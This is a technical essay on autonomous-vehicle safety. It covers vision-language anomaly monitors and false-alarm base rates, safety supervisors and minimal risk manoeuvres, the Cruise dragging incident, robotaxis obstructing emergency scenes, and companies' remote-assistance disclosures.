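None of these methods can infer that a vehicle should not cross a fire hose under pressure, but a vision-language model (VLM) might. A VLM takes images and text as input and produces text. Developers train it on enormous collections of both, so it may have learned about fire hoses from material unrelated to driving.

Runwal and colleagues showed five frames from five seconds of video to a VLM that Nvidia had adapted for robotics, and asked it directly whether the scene was normal or an anomaly. On practice clips for the British hazard perception test, it caught 51 of 66 hazards, or 77%, but also wrongly flagged 84 of 180 normal cases. Each answer took about half a second on a very fast graphics card.

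The researchers also tried compressing the model so that it would run on less hardware. In one four-bit format, it caught only 7 of the 66 hazards, yet its accuracy rose from 60% to 69% because it raised fewer false alarms and most cases were normal. Accuracy is a poor measure for this task, since a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 73%.

Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies*, ask whether the car did the right thing, which is a better question than whether the scene is strange. Their monitor first shows a VLM a short piece of video that ends before the outcome. The model chooses the action the scene requires, *e*, from continue, slow, stop and wait. The monitor then classifies the car's recorded motion, *c*, and raises an alarm if

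*c* ∉ *M*(*e*),

where *M*(*e*) is the set of motions compatible with the required action. In one clip, a billboard above a fast road shows a stop sign. The model answers that the car should continue. The car brakes to a halt, "stopped" is not in *M*(continue), and the monitor raises an alarm.

On 235 computer-generated clips, this procedure caught 85 of 110 wrong actions, compared with 59 when the researchers just asked the same model about the whole video. False alarms rose from 9 to 15 out of 125 correct actions. The improvement may be smaller on new scenes, because the researchers chose one of the instructions by testing more than 30 wordings on these clips.

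The misses are more worrying than the total suggests. In a variant of the test, the monitor caught 65 of 70 needless reactions, such as braking for a picture, but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard, which are the errors that endanger road crews. The underlying set of scenarios includes one based on Waymo's recall over flooded roads.

The monitor took a median of 46.9 seconds to answer on a data-centre graphics card. A car at 65 miles per hour travels about 1.4 kilometres in that time. The monitor also evaluates motion that has already happened. For now it is a tool for reviewing recordings, although it could in principle check a planned path before the car follows it.

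One way to reduce the delay is to run a fast detector all the time and call the slow model only when the detector raises an alarm. In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) built such a system for an autonomous boat. On 40 harbour scenes, VLMs that answered in under 10 seconds kept most of the scene understanding of slower ones. A boat can often hold its position for 10 seconds, but a car at 65 miles per hour travels 290 metres in that time, so it would need to begin slowing before the answer arrives. The system also never calls the slow model if the fast detector misses the closed lane.

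Another weakness is prompting, which *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?* (2025) describes as unreliable for detecting abnormal situations. The paper proposes a more structured procedure, in which people check the model's labels and engineers then use the checked labels to train a smaller model.

### One real alarm in 106

Suppose one scene in 10,000 is hazardous, and a detector catches 95% of hazards and raises a false alarm on 1% of normal scenes. In a million scenes, it catches 95 of the 100 hazards and raises false alarms on 9,999 of the 999,900 normal scenes. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or about one in 106.

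In general, if *p* is the share of hazardous scenes, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When hazards are rare, the share of alarms that are real depends far more on the false alarm rate than on the detection rate. Perfect detection would raise that share only from one in 106 to one in 101. For half the alarms to be real, the detector would have to raise a false alarm on no more than about one normal scene in 10,500.

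Published results hide this because test sets contain far more anomalies than roads do. Applying the formula to the two VLM studies gives:

| Detector | Anomalies in the test set | Alarms that were real in the test | Real alarms if one scene in 10,000 is hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runwal and colleagues, still images | 79% | 83% | 1 in 8,000 |
| Runwal and colleagues, video | 27% | 38% | 1 in 6,000 |
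| Adejumo and colleagues, two-stage | 47% | 85% | 1 in 1,550 |

The last column is only a rough guide. Adejumo and colleagues' normal clips show strange scenes in which the car acted correctly, so ordinary roads might well cause fewer false alarms. The first row is the most misleading because 79% of its images showed damaged roads, so a program that raised an alarm on every image would have been right 79% of the time. Runwal and colleagues' model was right in 83% of its alarms, which they regard as meeting their goal of at least 80%. It caught 47% of the hazards in these images, while their goal was at least 90%.

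Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars on the road and each checks one scene every 10 seconds. If the detector catches 95% of abnormal scenes and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones, the fleet gets about 34 real alarms and 3,600 false ones an hour. If every alarm caused hard braking, each car would brake unnecessarily about every 17 minutes. Passengers would get hurt, as test drivers have been, and engineers would soon raise the threshold or delay the braking, as Uber did.

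If every alarm went to a remote assistant instead and took 30 seconds to resolve, 30 people would be constantly busy. They would dismiss about 105 false alarms for every real one. Like safety drivers who rarely have anything to correct, they would probably become less attentive and quicker to press "continue".

Requiring two alarms in a row is a partial remedy. If the errors were independent, false alarms would fall from 1% to 0.01% and detection only to 90%, so almost half the alarms would be real. The gain will be smaller in practice because a shadow that causes a false alarm is usually still there half a second later. The vehicle also travels farther while it waits for the second alarm.

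A second detector of a different kind should help more. If the detector with the 95% and 1% rates passed its alarms to a second detector as good as Adejumo and colleagues' monitor, and their errors were independent, one in 17 of the alarms raised by both would be real. But the pair would miss 27% of hazards, compared with 5% for the first detector alone. The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the car responds. Weak evidence is enough to justify easing off the accelerator, but not an emergency stop.

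### Unusual but harmless, familiar but dangerous

Even a perfect measure of novelty would not measure danger. Aslam and colleagues give the example of a cyclist doing a wheelie, which their anomaly monitor would flag if the training data contained no wheelies. The vehicle may need to give the cyclist extra room, but it would hardly need to make an emergency stop. Čávojský and colleagues note that most of the odd behaviours they consider are not inherently dangerous.

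The opposite error, missing a danger in a scene that looks familiar, is worse. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) gives the example of driving slowly past parked cars because a child might appear. Nothing in the image is new, and the camera cannot see the reason for slowing down. A score that compares the image with the training data will not reveal the risk, because the training data contain many parked cars.

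Closed freeway lanes may be another such case. If Waymo's cars pass more than 10,000 construction zones a day, cones and workers are among the more common things in its data, so a distance score could easily be low while the car is heading for a road crew. The detector needs to check whether the planned path crosses the line of cones, which requires the plan as well as the scene. That is the strongest reason to prefer Adejumo and colleagues' approach, even though their monitor is far too slow at present.

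### Does broader training make a detector unnecessary?

Some anomalies exist only because of gaps in training, and broader training can remove them. The person lying in the road at Clausthal was no longer an anomaly after one round of retraining. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* similarly argues that familiar objects in odd places are a special case only for a model that has learned to expect each object in a particular location, not for one that recognises objects anywhere. If the driving software had a VLM's general knowledge, it might stop for the fire hose without needing a second program to flag the hose as unusual.

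The evidence on new kinds of scene is less encouraging. Adejumo and colleagues also trained their model further on their own clips. The monitor was then right 94% of the time on new versions of scenarios in the training set, but only about 73% of the time on new scenarios, which was worse than the 82% it had achieved without the extra training. The model had apparently learned the particular scenarios better than the general skill. A developer who tested only on variations of known scenes would get the 94% figure and could easily conclude that the monitor was ready.

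Training on driving data did not reliably help either. When asked what the car should do next in 72 clips, Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose VLM, gave exactly the right action for 31. A smaller model that Nvidia had tuned for driving got 18 right, and the larger version of that model got only 8. The smaller driving model was better at judging whole videos, getting 74% right compared with Qwen's 60%, but a model from the same family had generated the clips, which may have given it an advantage.

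These tests were small and used artificial video, and a company with millions of miles of recordings could do much better. But because of the heavy tail, a large fleet will keep encountering kinds of situations that are missing from its data. When the driving model misinterprets one of them, its confidence is a poor warning, so a separate check is worth having if it fails in different cases. A detector that uses the same camera and training data may well share the driving model's mistakes. The comparison between camera and lidar at Clausthal is crude, but a single poster is unlikely to cause errors in both sensors.

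Broader training also makes a smaller share of the detector's alarms real. If it removed nine out of ten hazards, one scene in 100,000 would remain hazardous. With 95% detection and 1% false alarms, only about one in 1,050 of the detector's alarms would then be real, and developers would be tempted to switch it off. To keep one alarm in 106 real, they would have to cut the false alarm rate to 0.1%.

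## Responding to an anomaly without a driver on board

When an alarm turns out to be real, a safety driver may slow down, pull onto the shoulder or stop at once, depending on the situation. A driverless car has to make the same choice and carry it out with the equipment that still works.

### Four responses, from mild to severe

| Response | Power | Braking | Steering | Localisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
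| Continue with more margin | Normal | Full | Full | Normal |
| Continue with reduced capability | Enough to finish the trip or reach a depot | Possibly weaker, but by a known amount | Reliable | Good enough to stay in lane and follow the route |
| Leave the road | Enough to reach the shoulder, if the car cannot coast there | Enough to stop at a chosen place | Enough to change lanes | Position relative to the lanes and shoulder, plus a view to the side and rear |
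| Stop in lane | Enough to run the brakes and steering until the car stops | Enough for steady deceleration | Enough to follow the lane | The path of the lane ahead, even if only from memory |

*Continuing with more margin* suits an ambiguous scene or a brief disturbance. In *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018) give the example of a car that drives more cautiously for a short time when direct sunlight hits its cameras. Adding margin is also a sensible first response to cones whose meaning is unclear.

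*Continuing with reduced capability* means that the car has lost something and gives up the manoeuvres that depended on it. Nolte, Jatzkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting Safe Decision Making Through Holistic System-Level Representations & Monitoring*, express this with sets:

*A*(admissible) = *A*(surroundings) ∩ *A*(capabilities).

The car may do only what both the surrounding traffic and its own remaining abilities allow. For example, a car that cannot see behind itself can still go straight on at a junction because it sees every road that meets there, but it should not change lanes on a wider road.

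The same fault is more serious in the left lane of a motorway, where the car would have to cross other lanes to reach the shoulder. A fault that requires the car to stop can also prevent it from reaching the shoulder, which is the best place to stop.

*Leaving the road* keeps the car out of other people's way, but it takes longer than stopping in lane and requires a shoulder. *Stopping in lane* needs the least equipment, but Törngren and colleagues warn that it can be very risky in a tunnel or in the left lane of a motorway. They therefore want the car to keep at least a basic ability to drive after a critical failure.

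### A stop from 65 miles per hour

Even the simplest stop involves a good deal of driving. A car at 65 miles per hour is travelling at 29 metres per second. If it brakes at 3 metres per second squared, which is firm but not violent, it needs

*v*² / 2*a* = 29² / (2 × 3) ≈ 140 metres

and *v* / *a* = 29 / 3, or just under 10 seconds. It covers three quarters of that distance in the first half of the time.

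During those seconds, the car still has to steer. A typical American motorway lane is 3.7 metres wide, which leaves a 2-metre-wide car about 0.85 metres on each side. On a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, a car that kept going straight would cross the lane line after about 41 metres, or a second and a half. By the time it stopped, it would be about 10 metres to the side of where it should be.

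The car also has to perceive what is around it, because the lorry ahead may be braking too. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, a review by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes a "Blind Safe Stop" that uses only the wheel-speed sensors and a steering-angle sensor. With these, a car can follow a path it planned before it lost its other sensors, but it cannot react to anything that has entered the path since then.

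Braking at 6 metres per second squared would halve the stopping distance and time. The ADS would have less driving to do, but drivers behind would have less time to react. Whether harder braking is better depends on what has failed and who is following, so a fixed stopping routine will sometimes be wrong.

### A nominal channel and a safety channel

If the software that normally drives the car (the nominal channel) has failed, something else has to drive for those 10 seconds. The usual design adds a safety channel, a simpler system that monitors the nominal channel and can take over from it. *Optimization-based Fault Mitigation for Safe Automated Driving* (2023) assigns the monitoring to a separate health monitor, while Törngren and colleagues combine monitoring and takeover in a "safety supervisor".

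In the KTH design, the nominal channel sends the supervisor its sensor status, its list of nearby objects and its planned path. One part of the supervisor checks for errors, while another continuously plans a safe manoeuvre so one is ready if control switches. The supervisor should also have some sensors of its own. It can send the nominal channel a regular "live signal". If the signal stops, which means the backup has failed, the nominal channel brings the car to a minimal risk condition.

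The supervisor takes over in any of these cases:

- The nominal channel reports a critical fault in itself.
- Its behaviour does not add up, for example because the car is not following the planned path.
- The estimated risk over the next few seconds exceeds a limit, and the nominal channel has not begun a safety manoeuvre.

In the basic design, the supervisor does not hand control back, so every takeover ends the trip. The KTH team therefore wants the two channels to use closely matching criteria for danger. The supervisor will strand cars unnecessarily if it is too sensitive, and miss the failures it is meant to catch if it is not sensitive enough.

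The paper also sets out which channel should detect which problem while the car is driving:

| Problem | Nominal channel | Safety channel |
|---|---|---|
| Danger from other road users | Yes | No |
| Fault in the basic vehicle, such as the brakes | Yes | No |
| Fault in the nominal channel | Yes, by checking itself | Yes |
| Fault in the safety channel | Yes, when the live signal stops | Yes, by checking itself |
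| One cause that disables both channels | No | No |
| Limits of either channel's perception | Unresolved | Unresolved |

The last two rows are the most important for unfamiliar situations. For a fault that affects both channels, Törngren and colleagues can suggest only careful design, because neither channel would detect the fault on the road. They also doubt that the supervisor can make up for everything the nominal channel fails to perceive. Simpler, more defensive perception might detect some of what is missed, but it would also react to things that are not there.

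A safety channel helps much less if it shares a blind spot with the nominal channel. Suppose, using invented figures, that the nominal channel misses one hazard in 1,000 and the safety channel misses one in 100. If their errors are independent, both channels miss one hazard in 100,000. If a tenth of the nominal channel's misses have a cause that also makes the safety channel miss the hazard, both miss about one in 9,200.

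A safety channel that checks for imminent collisions could easily fail to keep the car out of a closed lane. It would detect an empty lane beyond the cones and let the car enter. Its simplicity makes it easier to verify, but also makes it even less able to recognize roadworks than the channel it supervises.

Tests can miss blind spots that the safety channel shares with the nominal one. In *AD-EYE* (2019), a simulation platform for testing such designs, the safety channel can always override the nominal one. It monitors the surroundings using ground-truth data, which gives the exact position of everything in the simulation. This is a reasonable way to test the switch itself, but it can't reveal shared blind spots because the safety channel has perfect information.

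Simply switching between two channels is also crude. *The Safety Shell* (2023) describes an arbitrator, a program that decides which of several channels should drive. It uses two thresholds for a channel's safety score, one for "safe enough" and a lower one for immediate danger. If the arbitrator's other rules do not decide which channel should drive, the current channel continues until its score falls to the danger threshold, and then the car follows an escape path. This avoids an emergency manoeuvre every time the score dips.

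Nolte and colleagues object that the KTH supervisor can only replace the nominal channel. It cannot, for example, keep that channel running but rule out lane changes. They want a car to adapt its ordinary decisions to what it can still do. They think it may also need a separate fallback, because those decisions can take seconds and some errors need a much faster response. That combination seems right, because a car that can only drive normally or stop will stop far more often than it needs to.

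### Matching redundancy to the ODD

How much spare equipment a car needs depends on where it drives and what it must do after a fault. Ferreira and Fallahi (2026), in *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture*, built a computer model to work this out. Their hypothetical level 4 car has 18 main components, including eight sensors, two computers, two network paths and two power supplies. It drives in six settings, such as city streets in fog.

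For every fault, the designer chooses whether the car must continue with reduced capability or only perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. Continuing requires 70% of normal perception and 90% of normal control, while a minimal risk manoeuvre requires 50% and 80%, respectively. In the initial policy, the car keeps driving after losing a sensor, computer, network path or power supply. It stops if a steering or braking actuator fails, or if network delays become excessive.

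The model then checks each combination of setting and fault twice, once for the car as a whole and once for the front, rear, left and right separately. The car passed every whole-car check but failed six of the directional ones. The worst failure came when the radars stopped working in fog. The car could no longer measure the speed of objects ahead well enough, and fell about 13 percentage points short of the 70% it needed to continue.

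The same hardware passed once the designers let the car stop after any camera, lidar or radar failure, because stopping requires less of the hardware than driving on. Designers therefore have to decide what the car should do when one component fails before they can tell whether another is redundant.

Ferreira and Fallahi also show how a developer could save money by making cars stop more often. The cheapest design moved half of the rear lidar's function to the front lidar and cut modelled lifetime costs by 5.5%, but the car had to stop after four of the five types of sensor problem. They acknowledge that their costs leave out interrupted trips, towing and idle vehicles. The model also leaves out the effect on people stuck behind the car.

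All the inputs are synthetic, so the percentages don't apply to real cars. A developer could still use the method with measured data if the analysis also accounted for the drawbacks of each stop.

### Planning before the outcome is known

If a supervisor waits for a fault before acting, it may be too late to respond. Zheng and colleagues divide methods for handling contingencies into reactive ones, which switch after the car has identified a fault or event, and proactive ones, which prepare for several outcomes before it is clear which will happen. They use "contingency" to mean a "known unknown", such as a burst tyre or a car that cuts in. Engineers know what form it takes but not when it will occur.

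Their framework describes the car's motion as

*x*ₖ₊₁ = *f*_σ(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ).

Here *x* is the car's state, mainly its position and speed; *u* is the command to the steering, brakes and motor; *k* counts time steps; and σ is the mode, such as "brakes normal" or "brakes weak". The car's next state depends on its present state, the command and the mode. A change of mode can alter how the car moves, what it can sense or which states are safe.

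A simple *reactive* method calculates a safety value *V*, which measures how much room the car has to spare in the current mode. The car follows the normal plan while *V* is above a small margin and otherwise switches to a backup such as emergency braking.

A car travelling at 65 miles per hour is 100 metres from a stationary queue. Braking normally, at 6 metres per second squared, it needs 70 metres to stop, so *V* is +30 metres. If a fault then halves the braking, it needs 140 metres, and *V* drops to −40 metres. The car will now hit the queue unless it can steer round it. No reactive method can prevent the collision by braking, however quickly it detects the fault.

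*Proactive* methods avoid such traps by planning a tree of possible futures. The branches share an initial path, which the car follows until it can tell which future is happening. In simplified form, the planner minimises

Σ *w*_b × cost_b

over all branches *b*, under two conditions. Every branch must stay safe throughout. And any two branches must use identical commands until the car has the information to tell them apart, since it can't act on knowledge it doesn't yet have. The car carries out only the first command and then plans again with new observations.

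The review illustrates this with a car that may cut in on a highway. Suppose the robotaxi is travelling at 29 metres per second, and a car 30 metres ahead in the next lane is travelling at 17. In two seconds, it will be clear whether the other driver intends to cut in.

| | Keep speed until the intention is clear | Ease off at 2 m/s² straight away |
|---|---|---|
| Gap after two seconds | 6 metres | 10 metres |
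| Closing speed | 12 m/s | 8 m/s |
| Braking needed if the car cuts in | 12 m/s² | 3.2 m/s² |
| Speed lost if it does not | None | 4 m/s (9 mph) |

Tyres on a dry road can slow a car at roughly 8 metres per second squared, so the robotaxi that waits cannot avoid a collision by braking alone. The one that eases off can respond in time whether or not the other car leaves its lane. If the other car stays in its lane, the passengers lose about a second and may not notice.

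The weights *w* can reflect how likely each outcome is, but they affect only the cost function. The branch with a cut-in must remain safe even if the cut-in has a probability of only 5%. Zheng and colleagues suggest, as an illustration, that the planner might treat an outcome as settled once its probability reaches 95%. This threshold is only as reliable as the prediction software's confidence estimates.

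Proactive planning needs much more computing while the car drives. If five nearby cars may each cut in or stay in their lane, there are already 32 combinations. Developers have to prune the tree of possibilities so that planning keeps up with traffic, and they may remove the branch that matters. A plan also covers only the next few seconds. To protect the car after that, the review recommends that each branch end in a state that a reactive supervisor can keep safe, such as a proper distance behind the car that has merged.

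It is also difficult to choose when the branches should split. If the planner assumes that the other driver's intention will become clear sooner than it does, the shared path may leave too little room. If it assumes that the intention will become clear very late, the robotaxi spends longer driving as though both outcomes were about to happen, which slows its progress.

### Where the guarantees run out

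Zheng and colleagues found that researchers mostly use reactive methods for internal faults and increasingly use proactive ones for interactions with other road users. Methods for both problems often come with mathematical proofs of safety. The proofs hold only under certain assumptions, such as limits on sensor error and on how other vehicles move, but they at least make those assumptions explicit.

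Methods for handling unfamiliar scenes and errors of meaning rely on tests or statistical estimates and offer no comparable guarantees. A proof needs a bound on how wrong the car can be. If the lidar may misplace a barrier by up to 20 centimetres, the planner can leave 20 centimetres more room. The planner has no equivalent margin to add for misreading an officer's "stop" as "go".

Proactive planning can still limit the damage while a slower system analyzes the anomaly. The review describes work by Sinha and colleagues in which a fast detector triggers a slower language model, as on Christensen and colleagues' boat, and the planner keeps a feasible fallback path available until the model returns a result. Sinha and colleagues tried this in a driving simulator and on quadcopters that had to land.

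A robotaxi could use the same approach at a closed lane, with "lane open" and "lane closed" as the two branches and slowing down in its own lane as the shared path. That would probably have helped the Waymo cars that detected the cones but ranked them too low. It wouldn't have helped any car that failed to recognise the construction zone, because its planner would have had only one branch.

### The Cruise dragging

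On 2 October 2023, a minimal risk manoeuvre by a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, seriously injured a woman in San Francisco. Most of what is known comes from two reports that Cruise commissioned. According to Koopman (2024), who based his own analysis on them, the law firm Quinn Emanuel wrote 109 pages, mainly about who knew and said what, and the engineering consultancy Exponent wrote a partly redacted 86-page technical analysis.

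The events went as follows:

1. A human-driven car struck the woman and threw her into the robotaxi's path. Until then, the robotaxi had accurately detected and tracked both her and the other car, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*.
2. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped.
3. Its software classified the crash as a side impact.
4. Because of that, it began to pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. The woman was still pinned underneath, and Fortune (2024) reports that the car dragged her 20 feet.

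Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that Exponent identified in the crash, which the pedestrian survived. The car did not detect where she was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about its own position.

Pulling over is usually better than stopping in lane, and it would have been reasonable after a real side impact. Here the car had already stopped, and the only safe response was to stay there. So a developer cannot rank the responses once and always prefer the one that clears the road, because the right choice also depends on what has just happened.

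The dragging might not have happened if the car had followed a simple rule to stay still after a collision until it had located everyone it had been tracking nearby. The software had been tracking a pedestrian before the car hit something and lost track of them afterward, so this rule would have kept the car still. The rule would also leave some cars blocking a lane after a trivial bump, which is a much smaller harm.

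A safety channel might not have helped, because if all the sensors of both channels point outwards, neither channel can detect a person under the car. A safety driver could not have seen her either, but would have known that the car had just run someone over and would almost certainly not have driven on.

The reports deserve some caution. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but not General Motors'. This is more of a concern for the account of who was responsible than for the technical findings, which are unfavorable to Cruise.

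In early statements to some regulators, Cruise said the car had stopped after hitting the woman but did not mention that it had dragged her, according to documents that Fortune describes. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits. Cruise says the department cited this omission as one of its reasons.

### When a stopped car is in the way

In most other documented cases, the car caused trouble by stopping and staying where it was. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, collected incidents from news reports, a legislative hearing and city documents. They argue that a minimal risk condition lowers the risk of a crash but doesn't keep the car from obstructing others.

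One of the most serious recent cases happened in Austin, Texas, in 2026, after a shooting in which three people died and 14 went to hospital. A Waymo robotaxi reportedly stopped in the road near the scene and blocked an emergency medical vehicle, and first responders had to steer the robotaxi away by hand. San Francisco's transport agency has also reported robotaxis that blocked fire stations and drove into emergency scenes.

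During severe weather in Austin, several robotaxis followed their fallback procedure and pulled over, but they stopped in poor places and partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp.

Stops are worse when many cars stop together. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in the travel lanes of North Beach, a San Francisco neighbourhood with narrow streets, and could not move out of the way. Robotaxis also stopped in the road during a power cut in the city in December 2025, and people had to swerve round them. In 2026, many robotaxis stopped at once in Wuhan, China.

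A safety analysis of a single car can easily miss the risk of many cars stopping at once. If each of 1,000 cars has a one in 10,000 chance of stopping in any given hour, and the stops are independent, the fleet will have one about every 10 hours. Ten in the same hour would practically never happen. But if all the cars depend on the same network, map or software, one fault in it can stop them all. For a shared failure, a developer should prefer a response that lets cars continue slowly to a side street, as long as their own sensors and brakes still work.

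Tandon and colleagues' collection shows that these problems occur, but not how often. Five of its 11 entries come from one hearing in April 2024, and one concerns a food delivery robot. The entries have no mileage figures, and Tandon and colleagues call them a small sample from inconsistent reporting. They also count the Cruise dragging as a stopping incident, even though the woman's injuries from the dragging happened because the car moved off again.

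The cases also don't show that stopping is a bad default, because records of obstruction include only the stops that caused trouble, not those that prevented a crash. They do suggest that a car needs a suitable place to stop, and that the nearest place in an emergency scene or a tunnel is often unsuitable.

### Should vehicles obey people in the road?

Tandon and colleagues propose that robotaxis learn to recognise police officers, firefighters and road workers, interpret their gestures and spoken instructions, and change their plans accordingly. For example, a robotaxi would move out of an ambulance's way if an officer waved it on.

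Some of the technology exists. The paper cites a neural network that recognised traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time and took about 0.6 seconds to do so, during which a car at 25 miles per hour travels 7 metres. It also cites a review by the certification company TÜV Süd that found certain robotaxis already respond to police gestures. For planned closures, the US Department of Transportation's Work Zone Data Exchange lets road authorities publish lane closures and detours in a machine-readable format, although coverage is limited.

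The 97% accuracy comes from a test that used a limited set of standard gestures in controlled conditions, and Tandon and colleagues say it is unclear how well such methods cope with smoke, bad weather or a blocked view. Even at 97%, a fleet that met 1,000 gestures a day would misread about 30 of them. A car must also keep following a signal after recognising it. The Waymo car in the May collision recognised the officer's signal but did not keep obeying it.

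A driverless vehicle also has to determine whose directions to follow. A person in a reflective vest may be directing traffic or just walking to work. Tandon and colleagues want the perception software to report its confidence in both its reading of the gesture and the person's authority. The planner could then require more evidence for riskier instructions. It could obey "stop" from almost anyone, since stopping usually does little harm, although pranksters would soon learn to delay robotaxis this way. An instruction to drive into the oncoming lane should require much stronger evidence, and perhaps confirmation from a remote assistant.

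Nobody has tested the whole proposal, and the incidents in the paper show a need but not that the proposal would meet it. It would probably have helped where police or paramedics were standing beside a car that could still drive. It would not have helped the woman under the Cruise car, or in North Beach, where the robotaxis could not move.

Following an officer's directions also depends on the nominal channel, because understanding gestures and speech takes complex software of the kind that engineers keep out of a safety channel. If the nominal channel has failed and the safety channel has stopped the car, the car can't follow those directions. Someone then has to steer it away by hand, as in Austin, or reach a person at the company who can help.

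## Remote assistance as a replacement for the safety driver

A driverless car that cannot get past traffic cones by itself can ask a remote assistant for help. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies to ask how they use remote assistants. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compared the driverless lorry company's specialists to the dispatchers who already advise human lorry drivers. Waymo's reply rejected a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from start to finish, because Waymo's agents only respond to requests from the car.

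### One request from start to finish

The details differ between companies, but a request at the cones would go roughly like this:

1. The ADS registers that it is unsure what to do, and usually slows down or stops.
2. It sends a question, the view from its cameras and perhaps a plan of its own. Software passes these to a free agent.
3. The agent studies the scene. At Zoox, the agent can also see what the ADS intends to do.
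4. The agent answers yes or no, approves the plan or suggests another path.
5. The ADS checks the answer against what its sensors show by then, and follows it, waits or rejects it.
6. The agent returns to the pool and takes the next request, probably from a different car.

Waymo describes a car that delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter that path. It also reports that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests for help before an agent answers. A car may send a request even when it could confidently proceed, so a count of requests would overstate how often cars get stuck.

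If the connection drops or nobody answers, the ADS has to cope alone. One of Aurora's lorries might pull off the freeway, for example.

### Why an agent cannot react like a safety driver

Waymo says its agents answer a car's question in "a matter of seconds" on average. That is fast enough for a car stopped at the cones, but a car at 65 miles per hour travels about 145 metres in five seconds. In Tempe, the ADS sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before the impact. Waymo's median one-way delay for data sent between a car and a US centre is 0.15 seconds. With that delay, the first image sent at the alert would have reached an agent 0.05 seconds before the car struck Herzberg. Waymo acknowledges that it did not design remote assistance to avoid collisions and leaves that task to the ADS.

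Unlike a safety driver, who watches the road continuously, Waymo's agents do not watch cars between requests for help. An agent could therefore have helped the cars in Phoenix only if the cars had detected the ramp closures and requested help.

*Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) examines how several failures might unfold in a privately owned automated car. In some cases the car would have kept driving while violating traffic rules or its design limits, and Kröger and Brettin ask whether someone outside the car should monitor such cars continuously. That would bring back much of the safety driver's job, including the boredom, and add a transmission delay.

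### Advice, nudges and remote driving

Waymo has one tool that goes slightly further than advice. If a car has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at fixed angles, until it is out of the lane. Moving 15 metres this way would take about 17 seconds. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training.

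Tesla gives its operators more control. They can move a car a short distance forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it remotely. They can take over only at 2 miles per hour or less, and the car then limits them to 10 miles per hour. If sending images and commands took half a second in total, a car at 10 miles per hour would travel 2.2 metres in that time, plus the distance it covers while the operator reacts. Tesla did not disclose its actual delay. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on his inquiry, cites research suggesting that a delay of only 0.3 seconds can make remote driving dangerous.

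Tesla argues that its remote operators can move a badly placed car without waiting for a field crew or the emergency services. This is useful, and the car moves slowly, which limits the harm an operator can do.

### What the companies disclosed

The letters, along with answers that Markey's office obtained afterwards, allow a rough comparison:

| Company | What remote staff may do | One-way delay | Where they work |
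|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise | Not disclosed | Texas, Pennsylvania |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve a manoeuvre | 0.10 to 0.14 seconds, 0.5 at worst | Michigan |
| Motional | Advise, or direct the car to move or stop | 0.3 seconds from the car, 0.08 to it | Nevada |
| Nuro | Give limited advice | 0.2 seconds | United States |
| Tesla | Advise, nudge, or drive at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed | Texas, California |
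| Waymo | Advise, or use the 2 mph tool | Median of 0.15 seconds in the US, 0.25 abroad | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines |
| Zoox | Advise | 0.33 seconds at worst | United States |

Markey's office objects to Waymo's agents in the Philippines, who make up about half of its remote staff, because they hold local driving licences instead of US ones and because the overseas connection adds delay. The licence objection has some merit, since agents who interpret American signs and signals need to know American rules, though Waymo says it trains them in those rules. The delay objection is weaker, because the connection adds a tenth of a second each way to an exchange that takes several seconds, and the ADS keeps control of the car meanwhile.

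All seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. Motional did report that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now, but without totals, these percentages do not show whether interactions have become rarer. Motional also said that remote assistance had never contributed to a crash or near miss, while Waymo and May Mobility treated their answers to that question as confidential.

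Only Waymo gave a staffing figure. It has about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. The ratio is rough because some cars are parked or charging and not every agent can take every request. The letter that gives these numbers also lists operator-to-vehicle ratios among the things Waymo will not disclose. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a blog post from the same day, gives both numbers too.

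These figures do set an upper limit on the number Waymo withheld. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo's cars were making about 400,000 trips a week. An average trip could therefore use at most 1.8 minutes of an agent's time, enough for three or four 30-second requests. The true average must be lower, since agents cannot be busy every second.

Working conditions for remote assistance staff vary widely between companies. Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's work 7 hours and 45 minutes, with a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Waymo evaluates its agents on correctness and speed, and measuring speed could encourage hasty answers. The companies gave no error rates, so it is hard to tell how much these conditions affect errors.

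### Is advice a kind of driving?

In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman disputes Waymo's distinction between advice and control. He argues that an agent who tells a car the colour of a traffic light has done part of the driving. Waymo calls the agent's answer just one additional input, but Koopman points out that the accelerator pedal has also been only one computer input among many for decades. He thinks one could argue that the car drops to level 2 for a few tens of seconds while it asks for help.

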